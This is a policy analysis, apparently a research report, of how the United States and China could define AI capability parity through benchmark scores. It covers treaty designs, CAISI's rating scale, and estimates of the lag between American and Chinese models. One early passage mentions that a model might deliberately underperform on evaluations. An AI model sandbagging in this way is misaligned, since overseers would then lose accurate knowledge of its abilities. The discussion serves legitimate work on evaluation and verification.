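# Using benchmark tests to define AI parity between rival states

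## What would it mean to define AI parity by test results?

An AI parity agreement would be a pact between two rival states to keep their artificial intelligence systems roughly equal in ability. No states have signed one. The two states would have to define "equal", and one option is to put their AI systems through the same agreed tests and compare the scores. Capability parity is rough equality in what the two states' systems can do, as shown by such tests. The obvious example is the United States and China, whose companies build the most advanced AI systems.

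A benchmark tests a model, a computer program that has learned its skills from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (hundreds of billions or more in the largest models) that determine how the program turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so developers that do not publish their weights guard them closely.

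A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. Items range from a mathematics problem with a single right answer to a job that takes many hours, such as breaking into a simulated company network. In the simplest case, the score is the share of items a model gets right.

A model's score depends on how it is tested as well as on its weights. Testers surround the model with a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. They also choose its prompts, its computing budget and sometimes a round of extra training. These efforts to draw out a model's best performance are called elicitation, and they can fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists several reasons: testers may lack resources or access, nobody may yet have discovered the technique that would bring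 out an ability, and a developer, or even the model itself, may underperform on purpose. The paper adds that a good evaluation may need more than a list of questions, such as permission to retrain the model slightly or examine its internal workings. Two governments would have to agree on all this in advance, since they could easily mistake the effect of different scaffolds for a difference between their countries' AI capabilities.

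### Why a rival might want parity

Arguments for parity start from the fear that a lead in AI could reinforce itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explained how in *Part III* of a study of control mechanisms built into AI chips. A state with better models can use them to speed up research, including research on the next models, so a small early lead may grow. While it is growing, the states behind may find it practically impossible to catch up. Eventually the leader's new technology could threaten their security by undermining their deterrents, including nuclear weapons. A state that expects this has reason to act while it still can, either by stopping the leader's project or by taking risks to speed up its own. They noted that this danger would remain even if everyone knew how to keep AI under human control.

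The leading state could try to reassure its rivals with a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might pledge never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, and gives two reasons why rivals might not believe it. The first, the power shift problem, is that a state's behavior while others can still hurt it is little evidence of how it will behave once they can't. Penalties that seem heavy now may seem trivial compared with the gains from dominance, so an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the advantage and then break its promise. The second, the type shift problem, is that governments and the people in them change, so even a promise that was sincere when made may later be broken.

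Patell and Guest still saw a role for promises. They doubted that AI will give anyone a decisive and lasting advantage, and they thought restraint easier to demonstrate when rivals share that doubt. But the risk of war depends on what the rivals believe, and the specialists Patell and Guest cited disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. The two also mentioned deliberately preserving a balance of AI capabilities as a separate solution. This is attractive because the weaker state no longer has to judge the stronger one's intentions, provided the stronger one never gets far enough ahead for those intentions to matter.

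The burden falls almost entirely on the leader. Aarne and Petrie called guarantees of this sort "a big ask". They expected leading states to prefer a narrower pledge, a "sovereignty guarantee", under which a state may advance as fast as it likes as long as its AI does not endanger the sovereignty of others. States that are behind would see that by the time some unforeseen technology threatened them, they would have lost the economic and military weight to object. Their best time to press for parity is therefore early, when the leader has the least evidence that it needs to give anything up.

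### Three forms of agreement

Suppose both states accept one scale of ability, and let *a* and *b* be their best models' scores on it. An agreement could then take any of three forms.

- **Equal scores:** *a* = *b*. The same model scores slightly differently from one run to the next, so in practice this would mean no difference larger than the error of measurement.
- **A maximum gap:** the difference between *a* and *b* may not exceed some number *d*. This number is the equivalence band, the largest difference that the parties would still call parity.
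- **A common ceiling:** neither *a* nor *b* may exceed some number *c*.

Two states can meet one of these definitions of parity without meeting the others. In a hypothetical case, the gap rule allows a difference of up to 10 points and the ceiling is 60. If the American model scores 58 and the Chinese model 50, they satisfy both rules but their scores are not equal. Scores of 60 and 20 respect the ceiling but differ by 40 points, which breaks the gap rule. Scores of 75 and 70 satisfy the gap rule but exceed the ceiling.

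A ceiling produces parity only once both states have reached it, and then it stops progress for both. It appeals to people who worry about powerful AI as such. A gap rule sets no upper limit, but it lets the slower state determine the pace, because a leader at the maximum allowed gap must wait or help its rival catch up. Aarne and Petrie discussed two arrangements that would fit such a rule. In the first, states share access to their leading models. In the second, each state can veto the other's development, and a lagging state could use its veto to bargain for a slowdown or for technology. Requiring equal scores is the strictest version of the gap rule and probably the least practical, since every new release would put one side in breach.

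All three forms reverse the usual incentive. Companies now want their models to score high, but under a ceiling, each state would want its models to score low enough to pass. Under a gap rule, the leader would also want a low score, and the follower might too, since a poor result would make the leader seem too far ahead and entitle the follower to a pause or to help. A state might still want to look strong for prestige or deterrence. But the test would have to work on states that have a motive to score low, which is harder than ranking commercial products.

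Equal scores would not mean equal power either. Aarne and Petrie pointed out that a country with more computing capacity or more efficient algorithms could gain economic and military advantages by running its models more widely. A benchmark would show parity between two states with equally able models even if one could run ten times as many copies.

### Where the idea comes from

Nobody has yet published a full design for a parity treaty based on benchmarks. Pieces of the idea appear in proposals with other purposes.

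Aarne and Petrie came closest. They studied the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a proposed security processor that would be attached to an AI chip and could produce checkable claims about what the chip has done or will do. One use they listed was "balance of power guarantees", meant to stop one state from getting too far ahead in overall AI capabilities. Such guarantees could cap the inputs to AI development, such as model size or the amount of computation, or cap the outputs, which they took to include results on capability evaluations. They judged output caps more robust, because better algorithms let a state get more capability from the same inputs and so evade an input cap. They also called output caps "technically quite difficult", because the tests would have to give accurate results even while the state being tested did its best to defeat them. They touch on all three forms, since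 they discuss limiting how far one state gets ahead, setting caps, and the effects of "fully equalizing" capabilities.

Scher and Thiergart discussed testing as one of three things that governments might want to verify about each other's AI. They argued that, in a race, evaluating a rival's models could build trust that everyone is keeping to an agreement to move slowly, and that evaluations track progress in capabilities more directly than limits on computing do. They set three conditions for a valid test. The evaluator must have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets (the developer's weights and the evaluator's test questions), and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure. They regarded the first two as narrow engineering problems that secure hardware might solve, and the third as a long scientific effort still in its early stages. This is a problem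 for defining parity by test results, which depends more on the third condition than on the others.

Scher chose differently a year later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The drafters wrote that they would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Computation is a proxy that the parties can define and measure in advance. As precedent for a numerical cap, the drafters cited the Threshold Test Ban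 Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

Training computation becomes a less accurate proxy for ability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would produce a model that takes nine times as much computation today. They therefore proposed restricting research on better algorithms as well, which they admitted is controversial. A treaty based on test scores would not need that restriction to measure ability, because scores reflect improvements from any source.

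Scher and colleagues' main objection is that a test after training would come too late to prevent a catastrophe that a single model might cause. This objection also applies to any parity agreement with a ceiling, since a state would discover the breach only when it already had the forbidden model. Under a gap rule, a breach is easier to repair. The leader could share the model or hold it back until its rival caught up, although it could use the model for research in the meantime. The draft treaty partly addresses the objection by letting its technical body demand snapshots of a model during a monitored run and halt the run if worrying abilities appeared. Scher and colleagues also wanted evaluations of the models from those runs as a check on the computing limits, to help decide when to adjust them.

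### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides discussed guardrails for AI at the Beijing summit in May but signed nothing. In July, Sheehan (2026) wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the governments had agreed to establish a dialogue following the summit, but Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the governments discussed the idea in May without formalising it.

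Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry later called this round the first AI dialogue, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Afterwards, both governments issued closely matching statements announcing a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Neither side specified which incidents would count, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

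The one new commitment in November came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The Reuters report of his remarks, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also mentions "other safeguards" without naming them. Earlier that month, Bessent had said the incident channel was still being built, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik International, a Russian state outlet. Coverage of the summit doesn't make clear whether the dialogue also held a separate session in November. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

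As far as the public statements show, the two governments have not discussed capability testing; neither the September texts nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen mentions it. Parity would also contradict declared American policy. In the same remarks, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and in the week of the summit the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees the main problem as a "zero sum" American mindset that aims to widen the gap.

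The nearest thing to a call for verification came in September from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic. He urged the UN Security Council to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build systems that let governments check each other's commitments. He was not proposing parity, and had written earlier that month that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" for the United States and the world.

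### Sign nothing, or start with the tests?

Some American analysts want the talks to remain discussions rather than become treaty negotiations. *AI Dialogue with China*, which the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published a week before the Beijing summit, bases this case on two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships and seemed to work for about a decade. Then Japan withdrew in 1934, and the remaining parties found that they had planned their navies around limits their rival no longer observed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed less visibly, because the Soviet Union signed it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects an AI treaty to be prone to both kinds of failure. It argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count (roughly,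 the number of its weights) is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that breaches a treaty looks just like one that complies.

A benchmark score is an attempt to supply that equivalent. The point about parameters does not apply to it, because a test measures ability directly. The point about hidden programmes still applies fully, because a test measures only the models that a state hands over, while a battleship is hard to hide. The naval precedent also supports treaties more than R Street allows. Japan left openly, which gave the others warning, and an AI agreement that held for ten years would cover a great deal of technical change.

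R Street warned that finance ministries might agree on "verifiable metrics" because these look good at the end of a summit. The worry is fair because the Treasury leads the American side, and officials who do not understand elicitation could easily accept a number that means very little.

Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also thought binding, enforceable agreements were probably not achievable for now, but wanted the two countries to exchange technical knowledge. Sheehan thought the most useful topic would be how to test models for dangerous new abilities, such as designing novel pathogens or evading human control. China would bring experience to these exchanges, since its regulators already require companies to register and test models. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises, because experts can soon tell from a conversation whether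 their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. Both would still have to be careful about what they shared, because knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it.

Joint work of this kind would give both countries practice at something a parity agreement would require. It would be worth having even if no agreement followed, but it would not lead to one by itself. The tests Sheehan had in mind look for particular dangers, whereas parity needs a measure of general ability that both governments accept as a ranking of themselves. Sheehan also insisted that the dialogue must not become a negotiation, and would have American officials walk away if China offered safety work only in return for looser chip controls. A parity agreement would have to be negotiated, because the leading country would be giving up part of its advantage and would want something in return.

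## What do today's tests say about the gap between American and Chinese models?

The US government already publishes something close to a ranking of American and Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several leading Chinese models since September 2025 and now places them on the same scale as American ones. On that scale, the best Chinese model of spring 2026 was about eight months behind. Others, using different tests, have put the gap at seven months, four months, six weeks and 2.7%. The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Two governments that wanted to define parity would have to choose among such figures or produce a new one.

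### How CAISI puts models on one scale

A score of 60% on a hard benchmark may take more ability than 90% on an easy one, and not every model has taken every test. Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Statisticians solved it with item response theory (IRT), which places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) described adapting IRT by treating AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions.

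Each model has an unknown ability, θ, and each task an unknown difficulty, δ. The probability *p* that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving the task. The chance rises to 73% if ability is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. CAISI starts from a table of successes and failures, here covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Statisticians call this the one-parameter version because difficulty is the only number attached to each task. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

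One of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks has 30 problems and one of its software benchmarks has 489, so the largest benchmarks would dominate the result if every task counted equally. CAISI instead gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

Finally, CAISI converts abilities into points, like the Elo ratings used in chess. A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, and a lead of 200 points multiplies them by about three. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves a task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9, so it solves the task 53% of the time. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

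The formula rests on the strong assumption that ability is a single quantity. It gives the higher-rated of two models the better chance of success on every task, from geometry to hacking.

### Eight months behind, or two

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model's weights are open for anyone to download, so CAISI could run it on its own servers. CAISI rated it at 800 ± 28 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 ± 28, where the margins are 95% confidence intervals. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

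To express the gap as a length of time, CAISI plotted each country's best models by release date and fitted a trend line to each series. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The gap of 460 points is much larger than the statistical margins, so chance cannot explain it. The choice of tests may explain part of it, as the separate scores show. Claude Opus 4.6, the third model here, comes from Anthropic.

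| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
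| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **All domains** | **IRT rating** | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

In mathematics, DeepSeek's model is almost level with GPT-5.5. It is far behind on three benchmarks: a set of 285 hacking puzzles, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. A plain average using CAISI's equal weights for the five domains puts GPT-5.5 ahead by 20 percentage points. Cyber and abstract reasoning, each measured by one benchmark, account for almost three-quarters of that lead, and CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. Giving abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight was a judgement, and giving it a tenth would have made the gap smaller.

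The scores in the table also fit poorly with the assumption that ability is a single quantity. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the formula gives it about three times the odds of solving any given task. Yet DeepSeek's model scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks. Some of those leads are only a point or two, but all four benchmarks are in mathematics and science. DeepSeek's model is better at exam problems than its rating implies, and worse at long practical tasks.

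DeepSeek's technical report used a different selection of benchmarks. On those, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek could disagree by six months without either misreporting anything. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, but the two differed over which other tests should count.

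CAISI had seen a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. In CAISI's tests, the model scored 93% to GPT-5's 92% on one mathematics benchmark, but only 40% to GPT-5's 74% on a set of hacking challenges.

The next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came from Z.ai, another Beijing company, in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, whose items CAISI keeps secret, GLM-5.2 scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8. It beat Opus 4.8 on the SMT mathematics problems, 98% to 96%.

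These results seem to show that China cut its lag from eight months to six in one spring, though some of that drop may come from a change in the tests. CAISI's table of results for GLM-5.2 has no scores for abstract reasoning, which was one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest areas.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, for hacking ability. The main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can for each vulnerability, and it earns partial credit for steps along the way.

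UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% for Kimi K3, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76%. The gap was wider at the highest level of difficulty. Kimi K3 produced a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on 20, on average. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, although Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

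This is good evidence of a large gap in one skill, but weaker evidence of a general gap. The testers ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the testers also did not name the American models. Readers therefore cannot work out a lag in months. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also varied between assessments. The joint test gave it 24%, while CAISI had given it 21% two weeks earlier, with a standard error of less than one point.

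Later cyber scores will be harder to interpret. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). A low score for that model would partly reflect the company's safety decision, so it would be weaker evidence of what Chinese engineers can build.

### Independent estimates in months

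UK AISI also compared open-weight models with closed ones, on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. For now, this is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones are closed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the networks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. It says its setup probably underrates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

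The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is similar to CAISI's scale, but it gives each benchmark a second number, its slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and counted back to the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It was never shorter than four months and peaked at 14 in May 2024, just as a Chinese model overtook GPT-4.

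Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months during the first five months of 2026. That figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Epoch also said the true gap might be larger because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American companies don't always release their best models.

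CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 appears to be the latest government comparison of general ability. Epoch has since reassessed cyber ability, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

### Estimates in percentages

Figures that suggest near-parity are usually percentages. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the American model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, and the Chinese one was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0.

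Those points come from a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. The ratings follow the Elo convention, so a lead of about 40 points is small and means Opus 4.6 would win roughly 56% of its contests with the Chinese model. But many requests are easy enough for either model to answer well, and then the vote depends on tone or layout. Votes on requests for a polite email, for example, don't show which model could break into a network.

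Expressing the lead as 2.7% is also misleading, because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. If the leaderboard's operators added 1,000 points to every model's rating, no model's chance of winning would change, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The same calculation with CAISI's ratings would put DeepSeek V4 Pro 37% behind GPT-5.5, an equally meaningless figure.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial company's research arm, also publishes the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. By October it was about 3%, after the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A trend is more informative than a single value, but when scores have a maximum, the percentage gap has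 to shrink as both countries' models approach it, even if the leader is as far ahead as ever on harder work.

### Why the same model gets different lags

Kimi K3's estimated lag behind the US frontier depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In the week of its release, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and four to five months behind on Epoch's. Epoch had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated one from early results.

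Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regarded as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, but this even more flattering selection included no tests of cyber ability and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. A customer choosing a coding assistant might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis ranking, but a government that fears a rival's AI will speed up weapons research would care more about the hardest tasks, where the lag is longer.

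The gap was also wider on a secret benchmark than on a public one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which is secret. Possible causes include contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, and tuning a model to do well on famous benchmarks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspected such tuning in Kimi K3, saying its weaknesses "smell" of it. This was only an impression, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot. We can't tell from CAISI's numbers whether either cause explains the wider gap, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks. SWE-Bench Verified tests repairs to existing programs, while PortBench tests complete rewrites. DeepSeek's model also did badly on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which CAISI describes as public.

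A gap measured in months is easy to understand, but it depends on both how far apart the countries are and how fast the leader is improving. A gap of 460 points that equals eight months implies that American models were gaining nearly 60 points a month. Had they gained half as much, the same gap would have been sixteen months. If the leader speeds up, a follower can therefore seem to catch up in time while staying just as far behind in ability.

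All the lags so far are also backward-looking. They measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, not how long China will take to match today's best American model. Scaling01 tried to estimate the latter by extending the Chinese trend on Epoch's index to the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. The projected date was March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. That gap is about twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. Such projections are fragile, since one unusually good release can change the trend. But the forward-looking gap is the relevant one for a state that worries about what its rival can do today.

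### A test written by one of the competitors

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to advanced chips and has used CAISI's results to promote American AI. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also describes CAISI as part of NIST's effort to advance American leadership in AI. Whatever the merits of the evaluation's methods, a Chinese negotiator could easily object that one competitor had designed the test, scored it and publicized the result.

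In its DeepSeek V4 evaluation, CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and selected none of them on the basis of results. This rules out the simplest kind of cheating, in which a tester runs fifty benchmarks and publishes the ten that suit it. But the suite could still favour American strengths from the start, such as software engineering, in which American companies have invested heavily. Scaling01 objected to the Artificial Analysis index on the grounds that nobody should pick benchmarks and weights by hand, and CAISI's five equally weighted domains are open to the same objection. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because CAISI keeps its test items secret.

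There are still reasons to trust CAISI's finding that American models lead. Epoch, which is not a government body, also finds a lag of several months, and so does UK AISI, although Britain is an American ally. CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies, including that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Moonshot itself wrote that Kimi K3's overall performance "still trails" that of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading American models at its release. The American lead is therefore well supported, at least among released models, but its size, which a parity rule would depend on, is still open to dispute.

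Chinese experts tend to estimate a smaller gap. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it had narrowed to two or three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, considered Chinese models broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI's separate scores show a similar pattern, so the two sides may disagree less about the facts than about how much each ability should count.

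No Chinese government body appears to have published a ranking of the same models. CAICT regularly tests Chinese models with the help of an industry alliance, as the newsletter ChinAI has described, but those tests cover safety and do not rank China against the United States. If talks on parity began now, American officials would have their own scale and a year of results, while Chinese officials would have percentages reported in newspapers and companies' claims about their own products.

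## What rule could turn test scores into a finding of parity?

American and Chinese negotiators could accept every score that CAISI published for DeepSeek V4 Pro and still disagree about whether their countries are equal in AI. To turn the scores into a finding, they would have to decide which abilities count, how much weight each one gets, how large a gap to tolerate and how to treat measurement error. Each decision can change the finding, and both sides can work out in advance which choices favor them.

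### Which abilities count, and for how much

Suppose the United States enters Claude Opus 4.6 and China enters DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 is close enough to DeepSeek's model for the choice of domains to matter, though it was not the best American model when CAISI ran its tests. The table averages CAISI's benchmark scores within each domain, then averages the domains.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American lead (points) |
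|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 46% | 32% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 69.5% | 59% | 10.5 |
| Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% | 17 |
| Natural sciences | 81.5% | 82% | −0.5 |
| Mathematics | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.7 |
| **All five, equally weighted** | **70.7%** | **63.1%** | **7.7** |
| **Science and mathematics only** | **87.6%** | **89.2%** | **−1.6** |

Across all five domains, the American model leads by about 71 to 63. On science and mathematics alone, the Chinese model leads by about 89 to 88. Those two domains would need about 90% of the weight to produce a tie, and more to put the Chinese model ahead. But a parity rule could allow a gap. If the two states tolerated a gap of 5 points, China would only need to get the combined weight of science and mathematics raised from 40% to 60%, which would cut the American lead to 4.6 points. Its negotiators could credibly defend that change on the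 grounds that science drives both economic growth and weapons research.

They could also argue about which benchmarks to use within a domain. In software engineering, Opus 4.6 leads by 16 points on PortBench and by 5 on SWE-Bench Verified, so the size of the American lead depends on which of the two they agree to use.

Commercial testers already disagree about how to choose domains. One approach is to represent each industry according to its share of GDP. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called this a mistake because AI affects some industries far more than others. Their benchmark, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI's ability to improve AI. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

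That principle is nearly right for a parity agreement, except that the relevant impact is on the balance of power. The agreement could drop legal work and stock trading. It ought to add military uses, but these are hard to cover with any list of domains. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that small, specialised systems can be militarily important. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train a model that finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Tests in CAISI's five domains would not pick up such a system, and neither rival's army is likely to submit one for testing. A general benchmark can therefore establish, at most, parity in general-purpose AI.

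### How large a gap to allow

A gap of 5 percentage points may be trivial on one benchmark and large on another. CAISI's rating scale is a better basis for an equivalence band, because a given number of points on it always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Rating points can also be converted into time, if American models keep gaining ability at the rate implied by CAISI's figures for spring 2026 (460 points in eight months).

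| Band | Stronger model's odds, as a multiple of the weaker's | Stronger model's success rate where the weaker one's is 50% | Equivalent American progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±100 points | 1.8 | 64% | 1.7 months |
| ±200 points | 3.2 | 76% | 3.5 months |
| ±400 points | 10 | 91% | 7 months |

A narrow band would be very hard to keep to. CAISI's rating for GPT-5.5 was 261 points higher than its rating for Opus 4.6, although the models came out only 11 weeks apart. With a band of ±200 points, their developers, two leading American companies, would have failed a parity test against each other.

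Yet even a narrow band permits a large advantage on long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps and every step must succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job in 8% of attempts. A rival model that is 100 points better at each step gets each one right 97% of the time and finishes the job in 23% of attempts. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the models cannot fix their mistakes. Real agents often can, so the true advantage may be smaller.

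Ideally, the band would be as wide as the largest lead that does not reinforce itself, since the fear of a runaway lead is the main reason for wanting parity. Nobody knows how large that is, so negotiators would probably settle on a round number and revise it later, much as Aarne and Petrie recommended monitoring and renegotiating the thresholds that define which chips matter for AI.

The two states would also have to freeze a version of the scale. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the same two models 169 and 166. Epoch presumably re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive. This is sensible for research, but under a treaty it could put a state in breach without any change to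 its models.

### How to treat error

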